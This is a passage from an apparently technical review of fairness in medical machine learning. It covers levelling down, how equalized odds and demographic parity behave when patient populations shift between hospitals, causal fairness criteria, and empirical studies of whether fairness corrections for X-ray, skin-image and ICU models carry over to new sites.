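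Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found similar results in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which compared 13 methods with standard training on seven image datasets. They tuned each method's settings for each dataset, whereas Jones and colleagues used one setting throughout. An adversarial method called LAFTR improved accuracy for both groups on three datasets and reduced it for both on one. On the other three, accuracy rose for the better-off group and fell for the worse-off group.

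Two of the seven datasets are skin-image collections that Jones and colleagues also used. LAFTR raised the AUROC of the worse-off group from 88.4% to 89.7% on Fitzpatrick17k, but lowered it from 84.7% to 81.7% on HAM10000. The gain on Fitzpatrick17k is small, but it is the kind of exception that can occur when data are limited. Like Jones and colleagues, Tan and colleagues mainly conclude that many fairness methods do not reliably beat carefully tuned standard training.

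### Levelling down

In the example with base rates of 30% and 10%, the model that flagged 20% of each group missed 100 of the 300 sick people in the first group. This did not benefit the second group, where the model raised 100 false alarms. If the model had flagged 30% of each group, it would have missed nobody and raised 200 false alarms in the second group. Both models satisfy demographic parity and their error rates have the same sum, so neither measure distinguishes them, even though the second model is clearly better for a dangerous disease.

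In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making a better-off group, or everyone, worse off. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can first lower the threshold for classifying Black patients as high-risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point further false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap may remain. The hospital could still close it by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk, but then more white patients would have undetected cancer and no Black patient would be better off.

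They explain why ordinary methods tend to take that last step. A fairness criterion requires two rates to be equal but doesn't specify their value, so the method uses whichever value reduces accuracy least. Changing low-confidence predictions does the least damage to accuracy, and both groups have some. Changing a few of them in each group closes the gap with less loss of accuracy than bringing the worse-off group all the way up, which would mean overruling high-confidence predictions.

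Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn on the Adult data and IBM's AI Fairness 360 on German credit records. In each case the method improved the chosen rate for the disadvantaged group and worsened it for the advantaged one. They also cite a 2022 analysis by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap in detection rates by lowering every group's average detection rate. Fairness reports often don't show such losses because they give only the difference between the groups' rates.

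A loss for the better-off group can help the other group. If a clinic can scan only 100 people, withholding a scan from one patient frees it for another. The criticism that such losses are pointless applies where no such limit exists, as in diagnosis, where missing a man's pneumonia does not help a woman.

Tan and colleagues' benchmark includes GapReg, a method that adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between groups. On HAM10000, it narrowed the AUROC gap between younger and older patients from 4.1 to 3.1 points, but the worse-off group's AUROC fell from 84.7% to 82.6%. By their count, GapReg made both groups worse off on five of the seven datasets.

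The problem also arises in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce demographic differences in who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the company could satisfy the settlement's metrics by showing these advertisements to fewer people, because nothing required the total audience to stay the same size. The paper's tests with real advertisements found that the system reduced the measured differences but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

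Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead, which drops the demand for equality and sets a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as finding at least 85% of cancers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the demand for equality but also requires that the better-off group do no worse than it would have without any fairness requirement. This rule may be impossible to satisfy if nobody can raise the worse-off group to that level.

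*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares two fairness goals in a mathematical model of decisions about applicants. An egalitarian goal, which penalizes the gap between groups, can lead the decision-maker to accept fewer applicants from the advantaged group. Increasing the weight on a Rawlsian goal, which depends only on how the worse-off group fares, never lowers either group's acceptance rate.

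RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the training images, was the most successful method in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, although it was not designed for fairness. It left neither group worse off on any of the seven datasets. The accuracy gap between the groups still widened on five of them, sometimes only slightly, because the better-off group gained more. An auditor who looked only at that gap would have preferred standard training on those five, even though standard training was no better for either group.

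## When do fairness across groups and robustness to shift call for the same model?

Hiding group membership usually lowers a model's accuracy on the population it was trained on. If the model is then used at another hospital with a different population, equalized odds can help keep it accurate. Whether it does depends on why sex and disease are associated in the data.

### Why equalized odds keeps the loss constant

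Makar and D'Amour consider hospitals that differ only in how sex and pneumonia are associated, meaning the share of women among the sick and the healthy. All the hospitals have the same overall rate of pneumonia, and neither sex nor pneumonia causes the other.

Divide the patients into sick women, sick men, healthy women and healthy men, and let $R_{ay}$ be the model's average loss on patients of sex $a$ with outcome $y$. The X-rays of sick women have the same distribution at every hospital, so the model's average loss on them is the same too, and this also holds for the other three groups. The overall loss at hospital $e$ is therefore

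$$R_e = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(Y=y)\Big[P_e(A=0 \mid Y=y)\,R_{0y} + P_e(A=1 \mid Y=y)\,R_{1y}\Big].$$

If the model satisfies equalized odds, women and men with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores, so $R_{0y} = R_{1y}$. The bracket then equals this common value whatever the share of women, and the overall loss is the same at every hospital. In this setting, equalized odds implies risk invariance.

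Makar and D'Amour prove only this direction. For yes-or-no predictions judged by their error rate, the reverse follows from the same formula. If the error rate must stay constant for every possible mix, replacing sick men with sick women cannot change it, so the model must miss the same share of each. By the same argument, it must raise false alarms for the same share of healthy men and healthy women. For risk scores, the reverse can fail because two different distributions of scores can have the same average loss.

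*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) lets the base rate change by any amount in each group, so the overall share of sick patients may also change. It still assumes that X-rays of sick women look the same everywhere, as do those of healthy women, sick men and healthy men. The model's error rate in each of these four categories then carries over exactly, and so does equalized odds. The average loss can still change with the share of sick patients, because a model may be better at recognizing healthy patients than sick ones.

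The share of flagged patients who are actually sick also changes with the base rate. If a model flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, 80% of the patients it flags are sick when the base rate is 50%, but only 31% are when the base rate is 10%.

Research on robustness has found the same connection. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) considers models whose representations, among cases with the same outcome, have the same distribution in every environment. If we treat women and men as two environments, such a model satisfies equalized odds.

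### The best risk-invariant model

A model that gives everyone the same score is also risk invariant, so we need to know how well a risk-invariant model can predict. Let $X_D$ be the signs of pneumonia in the X-ray. Suppose that sex does not affect these signs and that a model can recover them from the X-ray. Makar and D'Amour show that the best risk-invariant model then predicts $P(Y=1 \mid X_D)$, calculated for a hospital where sex and pneumonia are unrelated. The argument has four steps.

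1. At that hospital, a patient's sex says nothing about whether they have pneumonia, so no model can predict better from the whole image than from $X_D$.
2. Sex is associated with $X_D$ only through the disease. Sick women and sick men therefore have the same distribution of scores, and so do healthy women and healthy men. The model satisfies equalized odds.
3. Because it satisfies equalized odds, its loss is the same at every hospital.
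4. Any other risk-invariant model also has a constant loss. It cannot do better at the hospital where sex and pneumonia are unrelated, so it cannot do better anywhere.

There is thus no trade-off between equalized odds and the best performance that stays constant across hospitals, but there is still one at any single hospital where sex predicts disease. In the training data that Makar and D'Amour built, a rule that ignored the lungs and called every woman sick and every man healthy would be right 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the association were reversed. A hospital that will use the model only on its own patients, and expects them to stay the same, gains nothing from giving up this signal.

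### What happens to demographic parity

Makar and D'Amour's third result is that the best risk-invariant model violates demographic parity wherever the base rates differ. Suppose that it gives sick patients an average score of 0.8 and healthy patients an average score of 0.2. At the first hospital, 50% of the women and 10% of the men are sick, so the average scores are

$$\text{women: } 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50, \qquad \text{men: } 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26.$$

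An engineer could make both of these averages 0.38 by subtracting 0.12 from every woman's score and adding 0.12 to every man's. Suppose the hospital then shares this adjusted model with a second hospital, where 10% of the women and 50% of the men are sick. Each hospital has 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The error in the table is the average distance between a patient's score and the true value, which is 1 for the sick and 0 for the healthy.

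| | Risk-invariant model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the sick (women / men) | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.92 |
| Average score of the healthy (women / men) | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.08 / 0.32 |
| Average score at the first hospital (women / men) | 0.50 / 0.26 | 0.38 / 0.38 |
| Average score at the second hospital (women / men) | 0.26 / 0.50 | 0.14 / 0.62 |
| Error at the first hospital | 0.200 | 0.248 |
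| Error at the second hospital | 0.200 | 0.152 |

The adjusted model satisfies demographic parity only at the first hospital. At the second, the gap between women and men is 0.48, twice that of the unadjusted model. Its error happens to be lower there, because men are sicker at that hospital and the adjustment raises men's scores. At a hospital where all the sick patients were women and all the healthy ones were men, its error would be 0.32.

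Asiaee and Aryan prove that this problem is general. Let $t_a$ and $u_a$ be the shares of the sick and of the healthy that a model flags in group $a$. If it satisfies demographic parity with base rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, it can also satisfy it with new base rates $p_0'$ and $p_1'$ only if

$$(p_0' - p_0)(t_0 - u_0) = (p_1' - p_1)(t_1 - u_1).$$

The same formula holds for average scores. In the example, both differences $t_a - u_a$ are 0.6, so parity is preserved only if the two base rates rise or fall by the same number of points. If they instead rose by the same proportion, from 50% to 60% for women and from 10% to 12% for men, the adjusted model's average scores would be 0.44 for women and 0.39 for men. Asiaee and Aryan also remark that parity is preserved when both base rates change by the same proportion, but this does not follow from their formula.

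On simulated data, the gap in equalized odds stayed at about 0.03 however much the base rates changed, while the gap in demographic parity grew from nearly zero to more than 0.2. The data were generated to satisfy the paper's assumption, so this result confirms the algebra but does not show that the same holds in real hospitals.

They also propose restoring parity by estimating the new base rates from patients without diagnoses and then resetting each group's threshold. In one simulation, this reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but it also lowered accuracy by about 2% and increased the gap in equalized odds from 0.029 to about 0.15.

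Demographic parity does protect against a different kind of shift, in which the proportion of women and men changes but each sex keeps its own base rate. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) prove in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that the overall share of patients a model flags stays constant under this shift if and only if the model satisfies demographic parity.

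With the first hospital's base rates, the adjusted model's average score is 0.38 whether the patients are mostly women or mostly men. The risk-invariant model's average ranges from 0.26 if all patients are men to 0.50 if all are women. A hospital with a fixed number of follow-up scans might want a constant number of flags, but keeping the number constant does not make the flags equally reliable. The adjusted model's error would be 0.30 if all patients were men and 0.20 if all were women.

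### The chest X-ray experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested their three results on CheXpert. They kept patients with confirmed pneumonia and patients with no abnormal finding, which left 21,232 X-ray studies, and held out 30% of these for testing. The training data had the 90% skew described earlier and a pneumonia rate of 30%, so 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia.

The experiment used six test sets in which women made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the sick. In each set, men made up the same percentage of the healthy. The experiment compared four ways of training the same type of neural network. Three of them penalized differences between the network's representations of women and men, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when two distributions are identical.

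| Training method | What the penalty compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing | Best when the test data resembled the training data, but deteriorated fastest as the association changed |
| Parity penalty | All women with all men | Smaller parity gap than the reweighted method, but a less stable loss |
| Equalized-odds penalty | Sick women with sick men, and healthy women with healthy men | Still used sex as a shortcut, though less than standard training |
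| Reweighting and penalty | All women with all men, after reweighting the data so that sex and disease are unrelated | Worse than standard training on data like the training data, but best on the most different test sets, with the most stable loss and the smallest gap in equalized odds |

The results agree with the theory. Across the four methods, a more stable loss went with a smaller gap in equalized odds but not in demographic parity. The network with the parity penalty learned to use sex in the opposite direction, much as the adjusted model above lowers women's scores to offset their higher base rate.

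The six test sets are a weaker check of risk invariance than they seem, because the share of women among the sick and the share among the healthy always change together. A model would have the same error rate on all six if it missed sick women 14 percentage points more often than sick men and raised false alarms for healthy women 6 points more often than for healthy men. As the share of women rose among the sick and fell among the healthy, the extra missed cases would exactly cancel the false alarms avoided. Makar and D'Amour would have noticed such a model because they measured equalized odds separately, but an auditor who used only the test sets would not.

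The experiment also doesn't show how much of the best method's success came from the penalty and how much from reweighting, because Makar and D'Amour did not test reweighting without a penalty. Each patient's weight is $P(Y)P(A)/P(Y,A)$, which gives a sick man in these training data about 17 times the weight of a sick woman.

Other studies suggest that balancing the training data can substantially improve both fairness and robustness. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to recognize whether a handwritten digit was small or large, with coloured noise in the image as a shortcut. A network with standard training reached 93.7% accuracy on data like its training data but 71.7% when the colour was unrelated to the digit. A network trained on balanced data reached 87.1% on data like its own training data and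 88.0% when the colour was unrelated to the digit, with almost no gap in equalized odds.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares standard training with 17 alternatives on three text datasets, two of them clinical. In the training data, the outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test data the ratio was reversed. It reports each model's accuracy on the group of texts that model handled worst, averaged over the three datasets.

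Standard training scored 57%. Discarding examples until source and outcome were unrelated raised this to 65%, and duplicating examples raised it to 64%. The next best method, at 62%, also uses balanced sampling. A maximum mean discrepancy penalty scored 58%, and an adversary that compared sources within each outcome class scored 56%. The examples were texts rather than X-rays, but the results are a reason to try balancing the data before adding an invariance penalty.

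### Why the association exists

Equalized odds suits Makar and D'Amour's hospital example because the disease causes the image. When the features cause the outcome instead, and a common cause links the outcome to the group, a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity. Veitch and colleagues tested whether choosing the wrong criterion matters in practice.

They used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and chose the reviewer's sentiment as the attribute that should not affect predictions. One task, predicting whether readers found a review helpful, is causal because the text influences the readers. The other, predicting whether the product was tagged "Clothing", is anti-causal because the product influences the text. For each task they trained language models with either a parity or an equalized-odds penalty, then varied the association between sentiment and the outcome.

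In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction gave the most robust models. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association reversed, and in the helpfulness task it eventually fell below chance. In the anti-causal task, the parity penalty made predictions more sensitive to sentiment, though it was meant to make them less sensitive.

Balancing the data also works less well in the causal direction. Schrouff and colleagues tried it on a similar helpfulness task with an artificial shortcut. The resulting model scored 57% on its balanced training distribution and 58% on a second distribution where the shortcut was also unrelated to helpfulness. A model trained on data balanced only for the outcome scored 66% on its own training distribution, where the shortcut was informative, but 56% on the second one. They conclude that balancing makes performance stable in this task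 but may not give the most accurate model. Their theory implies that a parity penalty without balancing would give a model that is both risk invariant and as accurate as possible.

The right criterion depends on how bias enters the data as well as on the causal direction. Anthis and Veitch show that, under their assumptions, each of three common sources of bias makes counterfactual fairness equivalent to a different group criterion.

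| Source of the association | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error: the group affects how people record the outcome | Biased policing affects which crimes enter the records | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome: the outcome and the group affect who is in the data | Sick people and wealthier people are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
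| Selection on the predictors: the features and the group affect who is in the data | Applicants' finances and group affect which bank they use | Calibration by group |

A counterfactually fair model can use only the features that the group does not influence. With measurement error, these features are unrelated to the group, so predictions have the same distribution in every group. With selection on the outcome, these features are related to the group only through the outcome, so they are unrelated to the group among people with the same outcome. With selection on the predictors, the group is related to the outcome only through these features, so people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group.

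Measurement error can make demographic parity the right criterion even for X-rays. In the earlier example, 20% of women and 20% of men are really sick, but the records show 30% and 10%. This could happen if doctors wrongly diagnosed 10% of all women as sick and missed half of the sick men. In that case, a model that detects the real disease perfectly flags 20% of each sex and satisfies demographic parity. Measured against the records, it finds 67% of the women recorded as sick and 100% of the men, so it seems to violate equalized odds, while a model that copied the doctors' mistakes would seem to satisfy it.

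Anthis and Veitch tested the equivalences on the Adult income data with a simulated protected attribute and artificial versions of the three biases. They compared an ordinary model that used the attribute with a counterfactually fair model. Under each bias, the fair model's gap in the matching criterion was at most 0.4 percentage points, while its gaps in the other two criteria ranged from 8 to 82 points.

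They also measured accuracy on unbiased data. The fair model beat the ordinary one by 82.0% to 80.3% after training with measurement error, and by 86.6% to 85.7% after selection on the outcome. After selection on the predictors, both scored 87.0%. For both kinds of selection, they prove that the best counterfactually fair model on the biased data is also the best of all models on unbiased data. For selection on the outcome, the proof also requires that the overall share of people who have the outcome stays the same. The proof doesn't cover measurement error, where the model learns from wrong outcomes. In that case, the fair model's 82.0% was well below the 86.7% of a model trained on unbiased data.

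### When sex really affects the disease

Most of these results assume that the association between group and outcome is purely spurious. Veitch and colleagues define this to mean that once we know a patient's sex and the features that sex does not influence, the remaining features give no further information about the disease. For an X-ray, this means that sex must not affect whether someone gets the disease or how the disease looks.

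Some results depend on this assumption more than others. Equalized odds implies the same loss at every hospital if the overall disease rate stays the same and each combination of sex and disease status has the same distribution of X-rays across hospitals. These conditions can hold even if sex affects the disease. The claim that the best risk-invariant model satisfies equalized odds and is worth using requires further assumptions, as do the links to counterfactual fairness.

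Breast cancer, for example, is much more common in women than in men, and the difference does not come from how hospitals collect data. Suppose that 10% of the women and 1% of the men who come to a clinic with symptoms have the disease, and that a scan shows a suspicious lump in 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without, in both sexes. Among 1,000 women, the scan shows a lump in 80 with cancer and 90 without, so a woman with a lump has a 47% chance of cancer. Among 1,000 men, the numbers are 8 and 99, so a man with a lump has a 7% chance.

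A model that uses only the lump satisfies equalized odds and gives every patient with a lump the same risk, which is 32% if the clinic sees as many men as women. This is too low for the women and far too high for the men. If the clinic used these estimates to decide who is offered a biopsy, a threshold of 40% would exclude every woman with a lump, while a threshold of 20% would include every man with one.

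The model's robustness would be valuable at a hospital where sex and cancer were unrelated, but no such hospital exists. The model therefore loses accuracy everywhere to guard against a shift that will not happen. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that the best counterfactually invariant model is not always the one with the best worst-case performance, because it must ignore features that sex influences even when they are useful in every environment. The two models are the same when the association is purely spurious and the data include enough combinations of group and outcome.

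Many women with breast cancer would not have had it as men. A counterfactually fair model must make the same prediction for each of these women as it would if she were a man, so it cannot respond normally to her tumour. *SPARC* (2024) therefore calls it too restrictive to remove all influence of sex when a disease occurs mainly in one sex, and recommends blocking only the unfair causal paths.

We cannot determine from any dataset which paths are unfair. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) treats race differences in disease as unfair when they arise from unequal access to healthcare, but notes that other differences in how common a disease is may not be unfair. Jones and colleagues leave this judgement to experts in the particular disease. Both kinds of cause will often be present. If breast cancer is more common in women and one hospital also refers very few healthy women, a good model should use the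 biological difference and ignore the referral pattern. To build such a model, an engineer needs to know how much each contributes.

Sex or age can also change how a disease looks, which *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) calls presentation shift. In Makar and D'Amour's example, heart conditions look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. A model then needs the patient's age to interpret the signs correctly, so there may be no set of signs that age doesn't affect.

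In Schrouff and colleagues' digit experiment, balancing failed when a single feature of the image depended on both the digit and the attribute. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 67.2% once the digit and the attribute were unrelated, and the network misclassified almost every image in its worst group. According to their theory, an equalized-odds penalty would still work in this case.

Neither method works if the image contains a second shortcut that nobody has recorded. Schrouff and colleagues added a small green cross to the digits. Its position also predicted the answer, but they balanced the data only for the colour. Accuracy was 76.9% on the training distribution but 64.7% when neither shortcut was informative. In a hospital, the scanner or the ward could be an unrecorded shortcut. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) reviews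 methods for training robust and fair models and concludes that most suit one restricted kind of shift and can fail when several occur together.

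## Does a model that is fair at one hospital stay fair at another?

The guarantees of the last section hold when hospitals differ in one known way, such as the share of women among the sick. Real hospitals differ all at once in their patients, scanners, referral habits and ways of recording diagnoses. Two large studies, one using chest X-rays and the other using skin photographs and intensive-care records, found that models often did not stay fair when moved between hospitals.

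All of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers ran models on stored images and records, and no doctor acted on the predictions. Even tests of this kind are uncommon in some fields. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 27 tested a model on data from an outside centre and 11 compared accuracy between groups of mothers. None of the 78 had validated a fairness correction prospectively, on patients who arrived after the researchers had finalised their method.

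### Thousands of models from one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 neural networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, has the same main figures as the preprint. It adds statistical tests of how the hospitals differ, and models that predict 14 labels at once. When tested on X-rays from the same source as their training data, these models behaved much like the single-task models.

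The total comes from combining four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The tasks were to recognize an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with no abnormality. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. The training methods were standard training, two methods that give more weight to small or badly served groups, two adversarial methods that remove group information, and one that averages a network's weights over the course of training.

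Yang and colleagues measure the fairness gap as the difference between groups in underdiagnosis, the share of sick patients whom the model classifies as healthy. This covers only half of equalized odds, which also requires equal false alarm rates. With standard training, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 reached 30 percentage points on some tasks. Different disease rates explain only part of these gaps. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced the test set so that every combination of age and race had the same size and disease rate, some gaps shrank but large ones remained.

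The team also measured how much demographic information each network encoded. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier to predict an attribute, such as age or sex, from its representation. Among networks trained for the same task, those that encoded more of this information tended to have larger fairness gaps, with reported correlations from 0.59 (collapsed lung, by sex) to 0.82 (no abnormality, by age). These correlations across trained models don't establish whether the encoding causes the gaps.

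Corrections worked well at the home hospital. For enlarged hearts, standard training left a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults. Adversarial removal and a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss both closed the gap with about the same AUROC. The result also held for the worst-off group's AUROC, so the corrections did not simply make the model rank everyone's X-rays badly.

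On the "no abnormality" task, models with smaller underdiagnosis gaps had larger gaps in expected calibration error, which is the average distance between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Given Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, we should expect a conflict of this kind whenever base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. These models also scored lower on average precision and F1, two measures that are higher when a model finds more cases with fewer false alarms.

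### Fairer at home, less fair elsewhere

Yang and colleagues then merged five other X-ray collections into a single outside test set and ran the Boston models on it: CheXpert from California, two collections from Maryland, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC on the merged set, regardless of the task and attribute.

Fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the home gap and the outside gap was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. For collapsed lungs, with sex and race combined, it was −0.50. In three more combinations the correlation was positive but below 0.5. It was higher in the other eight, including 0.98 for lung fluid and age. An engineer who knows only the Boston results can't tell which of these cases applies.

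A simple identity shows how the gap can change. Write $U_w$ and $U_m$ for the underdiagnosis rates of women and men at home, and $U'_w$ and $U'_m$ for the rates at the new hospital. Then

$$U'_w - U'_m \;=\; (U_w - U_m) \;+\; (U'_w - U_w) \;-\; (U'_m - U_m).$$

The gap between women's and men's underdiagnosis rates at a new hospital equals the gap at the home hospital, plus the rise in women's rate, minus the rise in men's rate. Yang and colleagues apply this to a model that learned to recognize normal X-rays in California, with standard training, and then moved to Boston. In California the gap was 0.1 points, too small to be significant. In Boston, underdiagnosis rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so the gap became 3.2 points. (The paper prints the California gap as −0.1, which would make the Boston gap 3.0, so the minus sign is probably a slip.) A fairness correction in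 California could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there to correct.

The identity also shows how a model that is fairer at home can be less fair elsewhere. Suppose moving to a new hospital raises men's underdiagnosis rate by 8 points and leaves women's unchanged. A model that missed women 8 points more often at home will then miss both sexes equally often, while one that missed them equally often at home will miss men 8 points more often. If every candidate model shifts in roughly this way, choosing the model with the smallest gap at home means choosing the one with the largest gap after the move.

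This decomposition doesn't explain why errors rose more in one group, but it does show that a correction made at the home hospital affects only one of the three terms. Yang and colleagues found that the other two contributed substantially in all the settings they examined.

### Skin photographs from four countries

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues found a starker case in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022). They trained a network on 12,024 cases from an American service that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs that clinics send in. The network chooses among 26 conditions and an "other" category. In the table, a prediction counts as correct if the right answer is among the network's top three guesses. They trained the network ten times and averaged the results.

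| Age | United States (home) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap (points) | 1.05 | 12.86 | 21.3 |

In the American data, the model would pass almost any fairness audit by age. In Colombia, its accuracy fell by 18.9 points for patients aged 65 and over but by only 6.7 for the youngest adults. That 12.2-point difference accounts for nearly all of the new gap of almost 13 points. The Colombian data include only 226 patients in the oldest group, so the accuracy for that group has a standard error of about 3 points, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large.

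Other gaps changed little. The gap between women and men was 1.2 points at the original site and 0.8 in Colombia. The largest gap between groups of skin types was about 6 points at the original site and 5.5 in Colombia, although the two darkest types together had only 53 and 131 patients, respectively. A model moved to a new hospital can therefore stay fair for one attribute and become less fair for another.

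Adding data from a third source helped little. When Schrouff and colleagues added the cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, which roughly doubled the training set, the age gap in Colombia was still 11.4 points.

### Testing which parts of the data shifted

To find out why fairness was lost, Schrouff and colleagues devised a test of which parts of the data the environment changes directly. They draw a causal graph of the patient's traits, diagnosis and images, and add the environment $E$ as another variable. They then check whether each variable has an arrow from $E$. An arrow means that the variable still differs between the two places when its other causes are held equal.

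Suppose a disease affects 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones at both hospitals, but 20% of patients are old at the first hospital and 60% at the second. The overall disease rates are then 14% and 22%. If we reweight both hospitals so that half of the patients are old, both rates become 20%, so the original difference came entirely from the patients' ages. If the rates still differed after reweighting, the hospital would have a direct influence on who gets the diagnosis.

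The test does the same with real data, using a classifier to estimate the weights, and repeats the comparison on many random resamples. Images have too many pixels to compare one by one, so the test compares the outputs of a network trained to predict the diagnosis. To check the test, the team compared random samples from the same dataset, and it raised false alarms 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. They also removed some young patients with acne from one dataset, and the test correctly detected a change in age and in acne but none in the images. The test can miss a shift when there are few patients, so a negative result does not prove that nothing changed.

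These arrows matter because each measure is guaranteed to transfer only under a particular condition. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of".

| What stays the same | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for patients with given features | $Y \perp E \mid X$ | The same features imply the same risk in both places |
| Demographic parity gap | $X \perp E \mid A$ | Women's features have the same distribution in both places, and so do men's |
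| Equalized odds gap | $X \perp E \mid A, Y$ | The same is true among women and men with the same outcome |

Makar and D'Amour's results rely on the last condition. The first condition does not protect group fairness by itself. Even if the same features imply the same risk everywhere, a group's error rate can change when more of its members have features that are hard to interpret.

The American and Colombian data differed in patient demographics, diagnoses and images. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 for the Americans. After the team balanced age and sex, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories still differed in frequency. The images still differed after the team also balanced the diagnoses. For example, among older women with one common benign growth, the typical American case had three photographs and the typical Colombian case had five.

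So none of the three conditions held. But they are only sufficient conditions, so a gap may stay the same without them, as the gap between women and men did. Failing the test is a reason to recheck fairness at the new site, but we can't tell from it how much fairness will change or for whom.

### A correction that backfired

The other case in the same study used data from one Boston hospital. The team trained a model on patients in the hospital's general intensive-care units to predict, from the first 24 hours of data, who would stay longer than three days. They then applied it to patients in the cardiac units. The general dataset had 17,641 patients and the cardiac dataset had 10,442.

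The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and cardiac units, but the size of the gap hid a change in which groups had lower accuracy. Patients aged 45–64 were among the lower-accuracy groups in the general units and among the higher-accuracy groups in the cardiac units.

The team next adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units.

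| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between age groups (points) | 7 | 0.8 | about 7 | 11.4 |
| Equalized odds gap | not given | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The correction worked in the general units, where the team applied it, but made the model less fair in the cardiac units, as in the hypothetical example above. An adjustment that helps 45- to 64-year-olds in the general units probably adds to an advantage they already have in the cardiac units. Similarly, enforcing demographic parity removed the gap in the general units but slightly increased it in the cardiac units, to 0.078.

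Here the test found direct shifts in age, sex, previous illnesses and treatments, but no significant ones in laboratory values or length of stay. These shifts broke both group conditions because the model uses previous illnesses and treatments as inputs. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the shifts stem from differences in the reason for admission, which influences almost everything in the record but was not one of the model's inputs. One published remedy, using only features that meet the conditions for transfer, would leave this model with no features.

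### Foundation models and shared thresholds

More recent studies examine foundation models, which developers train on large datasets and reuse for many tasks. The 2025 review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* noted that the field had no comprehensive fairness benchmark for these models.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of labelled diagnoses. In Boston it underdiagnosed women, Black patients and younger adults more often than other patients, and similar disparities appeared in datasets from California, Maryland and Vietnam. In a Spanish dataset, underdiagnosis differed between women and men by more than 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and between the youngest and oldest adults by more than 20 points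 for 45 of them. Some findings had few cases, so the most extreme figures are unreliable. On 666 Californian X-rays, the model's gaps between groups were larger than the average gaps of three radiologists who read the same images. The study shows that unfairness can recur in new places. This is compatible with fairness corrections failing to transfer, but the study didn't test that because CheXzero had not been corrected for fairness.

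Groups that CheXzero underdiagnosed more often also tended to get fewer false alarms. We would expect this if the model ranks patients about equally well within each group but gives one group lower scores overall. With a single threshold, it then misses more of that group's sick patients and flags fewer of its healthy ones.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, tested this explanation on 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public image models. They gave each classifier a single threshold for all patients and compared race groups separately in the Boston and Californian data. No classifier had a significant difference in AUROC between race groups at either hospital. The false-positive rate differed significantly in 107 classifiers in Boston, by a median of 12 percentage points, and in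 54 in California, by a median of 6.

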